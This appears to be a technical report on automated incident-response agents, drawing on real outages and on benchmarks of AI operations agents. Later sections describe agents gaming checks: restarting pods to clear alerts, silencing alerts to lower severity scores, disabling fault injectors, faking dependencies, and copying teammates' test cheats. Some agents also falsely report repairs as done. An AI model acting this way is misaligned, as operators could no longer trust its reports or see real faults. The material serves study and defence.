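A policy with blank fields is an obvious case for such tests. If a policy had ten fields that could each be filled or blank, engineers could test all 1,024 combinations. But they have to test data from their own systems as thoroughly as data from customers. Cloudflare's program relied on an internally generated file being valid, and Prince says the company plans to check such files more strictly.

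Tests can still miss a fault that depends on an unusual sequence of events. They also need to run the code with the right data. Testing Google's new quota checks with complete policies might have run every line successfully without triggering the crash.

### Off-switches for new code

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off. AWS recommends releasing a new feature with its flag off, then turning it on gradually. If something goes wrong, engineers can turn the feature off without rolling back the program. Google's red button could turn off the new checks, but Google had not used a flag to introduce them gradually.

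Google believes a flag would have exposed the bug in staging, where code is tested before release. Hochstein questions this because the bug had not appeared during two weeks of real use. His doubt seems justified unless engineers would also have tested a policy with blank fields. Without such a policy, turning on a flag region by region would have looked as healthy as releasing the code region by region did.

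*When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) concludes that off-switches are necessary but cannot replace bringing new code into use gradually. Google's switch took 40 minutes to reach every region, even though engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to become confident of the cause, and a switch is much less useful when nobody knows which feature to turn off.

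An off-switch can also contain a dormant fault. Cloudflare (2025) describes another outage, on December 5, that began when engineers used an off-switch to disable an internal testing tool. They had used the switch successfully before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules, and doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The change spread through the network within seconds. For around 25 minutes, it affected websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic.

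Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly supports off-switches, because operators need ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. An agent's operators should therefore test the switches on each kind of feature before the agent needs them.

### Releasing data in stages

Google and Cloudflare both released programs gradually but sent some data everywhere at once. If Google had sent the blank policy to one region first, Service Control would have crashed there within moments, and a health check could have stopped the policy from spreading. This would probably have limited the outage more than observing the code for longer.

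Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that releases settings and data files in stages, monitors their effects and rolls them back automatically. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

Releasing data more slowly has disadvantages too. Cloudflare wants to respond quickly to new bots, and Hochstein asks what new problems Google might create by letting quota data differ between regions. If a file took 45 minutes to reach the whole network and a new one appeared every five minutes, nine files would be rolling out at once.

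An intermittent fault would also let some files pass. If an agent kept generating files until one passed, customers would see no errors, but the database fault would remain. Once the update had reached the whole database, no file would pass. The agent should therefore treat a rising share of rejected files as evidence of a fault, even if the network looks healthy.

Releasing a change in stages doesn't prevent an outage if the harm appears after the last health check. Azure Front Door, which delivers websites through Microsoft's network, already released customers' settings in stages. On October 29, 2025, incompatible settings passed every check because the crash they caused came later, in a cleanup step (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). By then, the system had saved the bad settings as its "last known good" version, the copy it uses for automatic rollback.

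Microsoft increased the time for such a release from 5–10 minutes to about 45. It also made servers finish processing new settings before the release could continue, so faults like this one appear within 10 seconds at each stage. The second change is the better remedy where possible, because it makes the fault appear during the check instead of relying on a longer wait.

Google and Cloudflare also plan for cases where bad data gets through. Google promised that requests would continue if a quota check failed. Cloudflare's program now keeps using its old file if it cannot read the new one, and if there is no old file, it lets traffic through. These measures prevent outages but can make the fault harder to notice, because error rates could look normal while Google stopped enforcing quotas or Cloudflare relied on an increasingly outdated list of features. An agent would need separate metrics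 for these conditions, such as the number of skipped quota checks and the age of the feature file.

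## Two failures in which the corrective action did harm

Metrics can look healthy during a fault, as Google's and Cloudflare's could, but they can also look bad when the thing being checked is fine or the fault isn't in the obvious place. Acting on those bad readings can then cause damage. In October 2025, automation in Amazon's cloud removed healthy machines because they had failed health checks. In August 2012, staff at a stock-trading firm removed the working part of a release, which spread the fault to more servers.

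### Amazon: health checks that removed working machines

The outage started at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, when two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database service that AWS runs in northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but many other AWS services depended on the database and took much longer to recover.

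AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the disruption reached the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, could not start new ones until about three hours after the database recovered. By then, the program that sends new machines their network settings had a large backlog, so machines started running before they could communicate properly.

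A health-checking system regularly tests the load balancers' machines and removes failing ones from DNS, the directory that clients use to find them. That morning, it put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The system removed the machines that failed a check from DNS and put them back when they passed the next one.

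This flickering gave the health-checking system more work, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from an entire availability zone (one or more data centers within a region). Customers got connection errors if the remaining zones could not carry all their traffic.

| Time on October 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | Connection errors begin |
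| 6:52 a.m. | AWS's monitoring detects the health check problem |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover, and healthy machines return to service |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings again reach new machines at normal speed |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

AWS says this part of the outage ended at 2:09 p.m., but also reports that the 9:36 a.m. change resolved the connection errors. Network settings kept arriving late for another hour after that change, so the delays seem to have hurt load balancer customers mainly by causing automatic removals.

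Removing a healthy machine is a false abort, and each further removal does more harm than the last. Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second and each can handle 120. With all ten in service, each receives 100. If two are removed, each of the other eight receives 125, more than it can handle. Removing a fraction f of the servers multiplies the load on each remaining server by 1/(1 − f). C_undo in Elkan's cost rule therefore depends on how much the agent has already undone.

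A correction can also depend on something that is broken. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks caused automation to terminate machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. EC2 could not yet reliably start replacements, so Lambda was short of machines until 11:27. Redshift, a data analysis service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The replacements could not start, and the half-finished repairs left some customers' databases unusable. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB recovered.

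### Knight Capital: a removal that spread the fault

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings on Knight's August 1, 2012 failure in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

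Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. Orders for the program carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of an order had already traded, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

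Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg on all eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. When trading began, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

While this was happening, staff tried several fixes on the live system, including uninstalling the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, the share that reached Power Peg rose from one in eight to all. The SEC does not say when staff removed the code, so how much the removal contributed to the total loss is unknown.

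The SEC does not describe the staff's reasoning either, but they may have made the natural inference that removing the release would end trouble that began after it. That would have worked if only the code had changed, but Knight had also given the flag a new meaning, and flagged orders began to arrive on August 1.

| | No flagged orders | Flagged orders arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Works (all servers before the release) | Floods the market (the eighth server) |
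| New code | Works (seven servers before August 1) | Works (seven servers on August 1) |

Uninstalling the new code left the seven servers running the old code while flagged orders kept arriving, the same faulty combination as on the eighth server. To restore their earlier state, the rollback would also have had to stop the flagged orders.

Comparing the servers with each other would have been more useful than a before-and-after comparison, which points to the release. The seven servers with the new code were working and the eighth, without it, was not, which suggested either updating the eighth or switching it off. As in CloudKitchens' outages, the old version failed. In such cases, an agent should check what a rollback would leave behind before putting the old version on more machines.

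Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router from the market, even without knowing what caused them. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to do this. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool did not send automatic alerts or show each account's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. This is a reason for an agent to treat stopping and undoing as separate actions, since stopping the router would have been right even though uninstalling the new code was wrong.

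Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. An agent that included them in its telemetry would have had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before the market opened at 9:30.

### Why a correct undo can leave the metrics bad

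An agent can also undo the right change and see no improvement. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term metastable failure for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Retries are a common cause. A brief slowdown makes requests time out, clients send them again, and the extra requests keep the system too busy to answer in time.

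*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 such failures at 11 organizations, drawn mostly from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty releases, and an agent might try to roll back triggers like these.

They also caused the failure deliberately in a small database cluster that was handling about 6,200 requests a second. Clients waited three seconds for an answer, then retried up to four times. The researchers took away 80% of the main server's processor capacity for ten seconds, then restored it. Attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful ones fell by about 90%, to 600. The cluster did not recover during the 500-second run.

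When the researchers restored the capacity after nine seconds instead of ten, the cluster recovered by itself. It also recovered from a ten-second slowdown if they removed 78% of the capacity instead of 80%, or if the normal load was about 30% lower. Restoring the capacity was the correct undo in every run, but a one-second difference in timing could determine whether it appeared to work.

Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone. Let L be its normal load and C its normal capacity. Let w_L be the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w_C the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. The system is safe if

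L < C / (w_L × w_C)

Clients that retry up to twice can triple the load. If a service's capacity stays at 900 requests a second, it is then safe below 300. Operators usually run above this limit because leaving so much capacity idle is expensive. Recovery then depends on how severe the trigger is and how long it lasts.

Part of the AWS outage fits this description, although AWS calls it "congestive collapse." EC2 keeps track of its physical servers through leases, which a management program must renew every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the program tried to renew them all. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue.

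The original fault was gone, but the program was making no progress. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting the program's machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. The load balancer failures are a less clear example. Health checks that alternated between passing and failing overloaded the system that ran them, but the network delays causing this had not ended when engineers intervened.

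If an agent had restored DynamoDB's address and checked half an hour later whether EC2 could start new machines, it would have found that EC2 still could not, and might have decided that its repair was wrong. STRATUS's practical checks could lead to the same mistake because they require a healthy system. They would fail, and the undo agent would bring back the original fault. An agent might instead keep the repair but blame other recent changes and start undoing harmless ones.

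Waiting longer may not help. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load dropped. It is better to test the original fault directly, for example by checking whether the database responds, and to count retries separately from new requests. If the fault is gone but retries make up most of the traffic, the agent should leave its undo in place and reduce the load.

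It is hard to know during an incident how much load to drop. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, propose using models and simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable, which could help operators plan ahead.

People also misdiagnose these failures. During a 2014 outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database, storage servers overloaded a locking service with retries, then gave up and stopped working. Engineers concluded that the servers should have kept trying, and changed them to do so. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can make such an overload worse. About a year later, DynamoDB had a similar failure in which storage servers kept retrying.

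### Limits on automatic corrections

After the 2025 outage, AWS promised a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover, but did not say what the limit would be. The ten-server example shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a limit. The table gives the share of requests that succeed, assuming that traffic spreads evenly, broken servers fail every request, and overloaded servers still answer 120 requests a second.

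| Servers that fail the check | Remove all of them | Remove at most one | Remove none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, and it is broken | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| One, but it is healthy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Six, and they are broken | 48% | 44% | 40% |
| Six, but they are healthy | 48% | 100% | 100% |

If one server fails the check, removing it is the best choice because a mistake does no harm. If six fail, removing them all gains only 4 percentage points over the limited response when the check is right, but loses 52 when it is wrong. An agent should therefore be more reluctant to act when many servers fail the check. Many failures are also more likely to have a shared cause, such as a fault in the checking system. The table probably understates the danger of removing servers, because the four that remain would each receive more than twice the load they can handle and might stop answering altogether.

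Kubernetes limits how quickly it moves work off failed machines. Huawei Cloud's *Node Eviction Rate* gives the default as one machine every ten seconds, and warns that a higher rate may overload the cluster and slow its recovery. If 60 machines really have failed, programs on the last ones wait about ten minutes to be moved.

**Ignoring checks when many fail.** When at least 55% of the machines in a zone are not ready, Kubernetes slows or stops moving work off them. It stops in clusters of up to 50 machines. In larger clusters, it slows to one machine every 100 seconds, so clearing 60 machines would take 100 minutes. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* lists a cutoff of 100,000 machines instead of 50 for Amazon's managed version, so Kubernetes would stop moving work in nearly all clusters there. If every machine in a zone has failed, Kubernetes returns to the normal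 rate so that healthy zones can take over the work.

Amazon's load balancers have a similar safeguard called failing open. AWS's *Update the target group health settings for your Network Load Balancer* explains that a load balancer with too few healthy servers sends traffic to all its servers, healthy or not. By default, AWS requires only one healthy server, so the safeguard does nothing until every server has failed its check. If check results fluctuate but a few servers always pass, those few may have to carry all the traffic. Twilio's *How to use Health Checks to improve AWS Load Balancer Resiliency* describes this risk for a similar setup, in which a single address could receive all the traffic. Operators can make the load balancer fail open sooner by requiring more healthy servers.

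If the servers really are broken, failing open sends users to them. The effect can be worse than in the table because many load balancers send each request to the server with the fewest unfinished requests. So a broken server that fails requests quickly can receive more of them than a healthy one, as Cui notes in *Amazon Builders’ Library in focus 6*.

An agent can avoid some of this harm by waiting until a replacement is ready before removing anything. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a large gaming platform where a program managed a group of servers. If a server failed to send its regular signals, the program put it to sleep and woke another, but waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep. After several servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their signals, so the program put them to sleep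 as well. The replacements then became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The researchers' remedy is to delay each sleep command so that

sleep delay > wake-up time + signal timeout

The wait includes the timeout because servers can miss their signals at different moments, so some replacements start waking later than others. If waking takes 120 seconds and the timeout is 10, the program must wait more than 130 seconds. The researchers proved that this design recovers from a temporary series of crashes, assuming servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough are active.

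When the alarm is correct, this rule leaves a faulty server in service more than two minutes longer. If no spare server is available, the program keeps the unresponsive one and tries again later. A similar rule might have protected Lambda by stopping AWS's automation from terminating its machines while EC2 was having trouble starting new ones.

Asking a human to decide takes time, and the human can be wrong. AWS's automation acted on misleading health checks until people switched off failover, 2 hours and 44 minutes after AWS's monitoring had detected the problem. For the next four and a half hours, AWS would not have failed over automatically if a zone had really failed. According to Surfing Complexity's *AWS reInvent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), so many alerts fired during the outage that engineers needed fifteen minutes to find the one that identified the underlying problem.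 Knight, at its average rate of loss, would have lost about $150 million in that time, and its own staff removed the working code.

Human judgment is most useful for decisions that can wait, such as which version to install once the harm has stopped. Knight could have automated the decision to stop. The account that collected its unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not halt the router. Knight built up positions worth about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit could have stopped the router almost immediately. But the account also held positions from other sources, so enforcing the limit might sometimes have interrupted customers' ordinary trading.

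## Restarts that cleared the alert and left the fault

AWS's automation and Knight's staff made their systems worse by acting on misleading signs. An agent can also make the signs look better without fixing the fault. STRATUS solved eight of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks, by restarting the failing pods. In real systems, such restarts often have this effect.

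*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 scenarios covering the operation of live services, security compliance and cloud spending. It counts a failure as repaired when its alert clears, according to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues read the records of STRATUS's attempts and found that the faults in these eight problems disappeared once the failing pods had restarted. So STRATUS tended to restart the pods one by one.

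The GPT-4o version of STRATUS solved nine problems. If those include all eight that restarts could solve, it solved only one of the ten that restarts could not.

### Why the faults disappeared

A fault injector is a program that breaks a test system on purpose. Suppose one slows all network traffic to a pod named cart-1. Requests time out and an alert fires. The agent deletes the pod, and Kubernetes creates cart-2 from the same template. The injector still targets cart-1, so cart-2 works normally and the alert clears without the agent needing to find out that the network was slow.

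If the fault had been a wrong port number in the template, cart-2 would have had the same number and the alert would have returned. Chen and colleagues warn that restarts may not work in practice for this reason, especially when the cause is a misconfiguration or a hardware defect.

Clark and colleagues, who built the benchmark SREGym, cite this result as a case of agents exploiting a benchmark. They write that a generic restart loop can "solve" the eight problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. But the new pods no longer had the injected fault, so the test system may really have recovered, and the alert may have cleared correctly. The eight successes are still poor evidence that STRATUS could repair a real system, because the injected fault was much easier to remove than the real faults it represented.

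Kubernetes can cause the same problem without any agent, because it restarts failed programs automatically. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) warns that these recovery mechanisms may mask an injected fault, so it checks logs, metrics and connections after each injection to confirm that the system is broken.

### How SREGym makes a restart insufficient

SREGym introduces defects, such as a wrong port in a service's configuration, a buggy version of a program, or a disk that returns errors. A new pod gets the same wrong port, and a pod that restarts on the same machine reads from the same faulty disk. Some other testing tools produce symptoms directly by killing pods or dropping network packets, and the problem ends only when the tool stops. By Clark and colleagues' count, six of ITBench's 36 scenarios for live services use such a tool.

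SREGym also hides its injector behind a proxy. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, the injector runs as an identifiable pod, so an agent could find it and turn it off. That would end the failure without showing that the agent can repair real systems, which have no injector.

SREGym checks the live system instead of the alerts. Each problem has its own check for whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. The check uses the share of users' requests that succeed and the state of the programs and of Kubernetes. An agent would fail if it cleared the alert by restarting a pod but left the pod's wrong port in place.

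Only part of this check would work outside a benchmark. Clark and colleagues can test for the fault because they put it there, but engineers in a real incident usually don't know at first what the fault is. Until they identify it, they can only check whether the system is healthy.

Requiring the fault to be gone can also be too strict. If a disk starts to fail and an agent moves the database to another machine, users get their service back even though the disk is still broken. Chen and colleagues cite moving work off a faulty machine as an example of a successful mitigation, but a check that required a working disk would reject it.

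### The case for restarting first

Engineers often restore service before they understand a failure. Chen and colleagues point out that users are without service until somebody mitigates the failure, while finding the cause can usually wait. Restarting a service or reversing a recent change may work even if nobody knows what went wrong. In SREGym, agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the failure in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the conditions.

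Some repairs also require a restart. In SREGym, an agent dealing with a metastable failure may have to remove a limit on processor time or memory and then restart the application to clear the self-sustaining overload.

Suppose a service leaks memory and fails after ten hours. A restart takes 30 seconds, and engineers need two days to find the leak. Restarting the service every ten hours makes it unavailable for about 0.08% of the time, which just meets a 99.9% availability objective. An agent that waited to restart the service until the leak was found would leave users without it for two days.

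This argument depends on someone continuing to look for the leak. If the agent closes the incident because the alert has cleared, people may stop looking. If traffic then doubles and the service fails every five hours, the restarts take up 0.17% of the time and the service misses its objective. A restart also erases what the program held in memory, which may be the best evidence of the cause, so the agent should save it first if it can do so quickly.

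Frequent restarts can also prevent an alert from firing. Suppose a misconfigured service works for two minutes after each restart and then fails every request, and its alert fires only after ten minutes of continuous errors. If an agent restarts the service every nine minutes, each period of errors lasts seven minutes and the alert never fires, although the service fails 78% of the time. Counting restarts as a health metric would make this pattern obvious.

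Restarts do not repair damaged data either. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials in which agents had to repair live applications. In 507 of the failed trials, the agent left the fault's damage in place, such as duplicate or inconsistent records. A restarted program can look healthy while still using such records.

Restarts are still useful for testing a repair. After an agent finishes, Fu and colleagues restart the affected service or trigger the fault again. In 782 failed trials, the change was in place when the agent finished but failed this test. An agent could run the same test before deciding that its repair is permanent, though this would briefly interrupt the service.

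### Mitigation, exploitation and tampering

A metric can improve while a fault remains for three different reasons, which call for different responses.

| | What happens to the service | Why the metric improves | What operators should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mitigation hides the fault | It recovers, perhaps only for a while | The service really is better | Keep the mitigation and look for the fault |
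| An action exploits a flaw in the check | It stays broken in some way the check misses | The check covers too little | Undo the action and improve the check |
| The agent changes the measure | It stays as it was | The number no longer means the same thing | Restore the measure and block the agent from editing it |

Restarting a leaking service is a mitigation, but restarting it every nine minutes to stop an alert from firing is metric gaming because it exploits a flaw in the alert. Raising the alert's threshold is also metric gaming because it changes the measure.

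AI researchers usually call this behavior reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, defines it as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work. It lists altering the evaluation machinery separately from exploiting gaps in the checks. It counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show what it was trying to do. The agent's own explanation can support that judgment, but the benchmark never requires one because some models explain much more than others.

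An agent can receive undeserved credit without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests it had been asked for but put them in a new file instead of the required one. It still received credit because of a flaw in the grading, and there is no sign that it tried to exploit the flaw.

Operators can decide whether to undo a change without knowing why the agent made it, because a silenced alert is equally misleading whatever the reason. They do need to know the agent's purpose to decide how much to trust it in future.

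### Lowering the severity score by silencing alerts

STRATUS's formal rule would accept an action that lowers the severity score without fixing the fault. For example, if alerts, violations and unhealthy nodes each have a weight of 1 in the score, silencing four of five active alerts would lower it by 4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active alerts | 5 | 1 |
| Violations | 3 | 3 |
| Unhealthy nodes | 2 | 2 |
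| Severity score | 10 | 6 |

The score falls from 10 to 6, so the change commits, although nothing has improved for users. Different weights would not help, because silencing four alerts lowers the score by 4w₁ for any positive weight w₁.

Silencing alerts can also hide new harm. If the same repair causes three more violations, doubling the total, the final score is 9. That is still below 10, so the agent keeps the repair.

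The false reading can then cause a wrong decision later. Suppose the score is 6 when the agent begins a second repair, which fixes two violations. During that repair, an engineer notices the silenced alerts and turns them back on. The restored alerts add 4 to the score and the repair subtracts 2, so the score ends at 8. The agent then undoes the useful repair because 8 is higher than 6.

STRATUS's three practical checks are harder to fool, because silencing the alerts would satisfy only one of them.

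### Which metrics are harder to game

An agent with permission can silence an alert with a single command. It can improve the component count by deleting a broken component or weakening the health check. Error rates measured at the server are somewhat harder to manipulate, but they depend on which requests arrive.

Suppose customers send 1,000 requests a minute, and 300 fail because they use a broken feature. An agent blocks all requests for that feature before they reach the server.

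| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that reach the server | 1,000 | 700 |
| Error rate at the server | 30% | 0% |
| Failure rate seen by customers | 30% | 30% |

The server's error rate falls to zero because it no longer receives the requests that would fail. Customers still see the blocked requests as failures, so the agent has to get the 300 requests answered to lower the failure rate customers see.

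Measuring from the client's side also covers everything between the customer and the server, including the network and load balancers. Operators can send test requests from machines that the agent cannot access, which makes the results hard for the agent to alter.

If these tests check only status codes, a service can pass by returning an empty page marked as a success. An agent could also make the service recognize the test requests and treat them specially. Operators can reduce both risks by verifying the content of the replies and varying the requests so they resemble real traffic.

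Where requests are counted also matters. *SRE-Marathon* measures harm by adding the share of requests that fail to the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, then multiplying the sum by the number of requests at the application's entry point. In the example, this measure would fall from 300 harmed requests a minute to zero if the agent blocked the requests before the entry point. Comparing the number of requests customers sent with the number that arrived would reveal the missing requests.

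Restricting an agent's permissions gives further protection. In Incident-Arena, agents can read metrics and logs but cannot reach the databases that store them, so they cannot rewrite the readings. They can still change the system in ways that make the readings look better. People outside the organization may also be able to write into the telemetry an agent reads.

### Evidence that agents game checks

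*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that had to get software running, a task close to operations work. Some of the software needed a missing component, and tests passed only because an agent had made its own replacement. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but did not prevent it, and some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. The samples were small, so the study shows this can happen but not how often to expect it.

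Fu and colleagues had AI models read the records of their 3,000 repair trials to look for gaming. Four models judged the same 2,272 trials, and their results differed greatly.

| Judge | Trials it considered at least suspicious | Trials it considered deliberate exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

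Fu and colleagues report attempted gaming by every model they tested, but they based that finding on verdicts from GPT-6 Astra, the strictest of the four judges. They also say their comparison does not show which judge is most accurate. The judges' rankings of trials by suspicion matched more closely, so their scores may help choose which trials a person should read.

A false report of success may also be an honest mistake. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues ran a program that put a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. In each of those 11, it had made a successful test write to the database in the moment before the fault returned. Like the engineers who watched Cloudflare's network recover and fail, the agent had a real healthy reading that was little evidence the fault was gone. The service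 failed checks under continued traffic in all 11 trials.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that work in teams can learn from each other how to game a check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited altering or bypassing the tests, or writing code that handled particular test inputs specially. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem.

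These results come from several of the experiments. Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work, which labeled each submission accepted or rejected.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
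| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The statement about acceptance had a large effect even on agents working alone. Of 68 agents that saw it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the statement. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. The record also shows them a method that works, which may explain why many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

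Correcting the record afterward helped only partly. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, and 20% of agents cheated in that case. But 82% cheated despite the same warning if the record already labeled the cheat as accepted.

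The habit of cheating carried over to new problems mainly within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if the first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see six neighbors' work without any labels. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

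The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so this difference may not hold in other settings.

### How far this applies to operations work

Vaid's percentages are unlikely to apply directly to agents that run live systems. Every task was a programming problem that could be passed only by cheating, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In operations, a real repair usually clears the alert, so an agent has less reason to cheat.

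The closest equivalent is an alert that stays on after a correct repair because its threshold was badly chosen. If the agent's task ends only when the alert clears, the agent has to choose, as Vaid's agents did, between reporting that the alert is wrong and making it go away. Operators can make honesty easier by letting the agent finish the task with a report that the check seems faulty.

Operations agents may also consult an equivalent of the shared record, a history of past incidents. If a system marks an incident as resolved whenever its alert clears, restarts will be recorded there as successful repairs, even for faults that came back the next day. Later agents might copy these restarts more readily than Vaid's agents copied cheats, since nobody has forbidden restarts. No experiment has tested this, but it could happen without any agent intending to cheat.

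Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. For an incident, operators could wait to mark it resolved until requests from outside the system have succeeded for some time. Until then, they could record a restart as a mitigation with the cause unknown. If the fault returns, they should correct the old entry. Most of Vaid's agents still copied a cheat after an audit had reversed its acceptance, so removing the entry from what agents can read might work better than correcting it, but Vaid did not test that.

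## InfraBench: repairs that work at once and fail later

Waiting before marking an incident resolved helps only if someone then checks for the right problems. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an agent's repair works at first, whether it lasts, and what the agent leaves behind.

The benchmark has 12 tasks, such as restoring power to a server, repairing a storage cluster and recovering a database. Depending on the task, the agent works in a container, on a group of virtual machines or on physical servers. It has administrator rights and usually gets 30 minutes. Its instructions describe the job but not the checks that decide its score. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent program and model, with three attempts at each task, and rebuilt the system before every attempt.

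### Four kinds of check

InfraBench can check a system at four points:

1. Immediately after the repair, to see whether the agent did what the task required.
2. Under continued load, to see whether the system keeps working.
3. After a restart, to see whether the repair is still in place.
4. After removal, to see whether the agent took out everything it should have, without leaving old settings, installation files or open incident records behind.

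Few systems need all four, and not every task includes them. For their main result, Gao and colleagues sorted the individual checks into three groups by what they test.

| Type of check | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: the service works and its data are consistent | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability: the repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
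| Cleanup: nothing is left over from the fault or the repair | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The three rates cover different mixes of tasks, not successive stages of the same repairs, so their product, 29%, is not the share of repairs that pass everything. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks. Agents passed 1 of 54 in one task and 188 of 432 in the other. If both tasks counted equally, the cleanup rate would be 23%. Agents clearly left a lot undone in these two tasks, but the result doesn't show how often they do so elsewhere.

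The best combination, Claude Code with the model Fable 5, had an average score of 89.2% but completed only 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). The average is higher because it includes partial credit. For most tasks, each check has a weight of

w = (1 − p) + 0.1

where p is the share of all attempts that passed it. A check that 95% of attempts pass has a weight of 0.15, and one that 5% pass has a weight of 1.05. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an attempt that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest scores about 0.53 instead of 0.875.

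These weights reflect how rarely agents pass a check, which may have little to do with the harm a failure causes. An agent can lose more points for a forgotten incident record than for a broken connection. The share of perfect attempts avoids this problem and is more useful to an operator who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Repairs that looked finished

One task recreates an incident at a university computing center that used Pelican, software for sharing scientific data. Engineers had rebuilt a data server, which gave it a new cryptographic key. The central registry still had the old key, so clients could no longer get their data. Some agents saw that the server's status was "approved" and stopped without comparing the keys, which left the old key in the registry.

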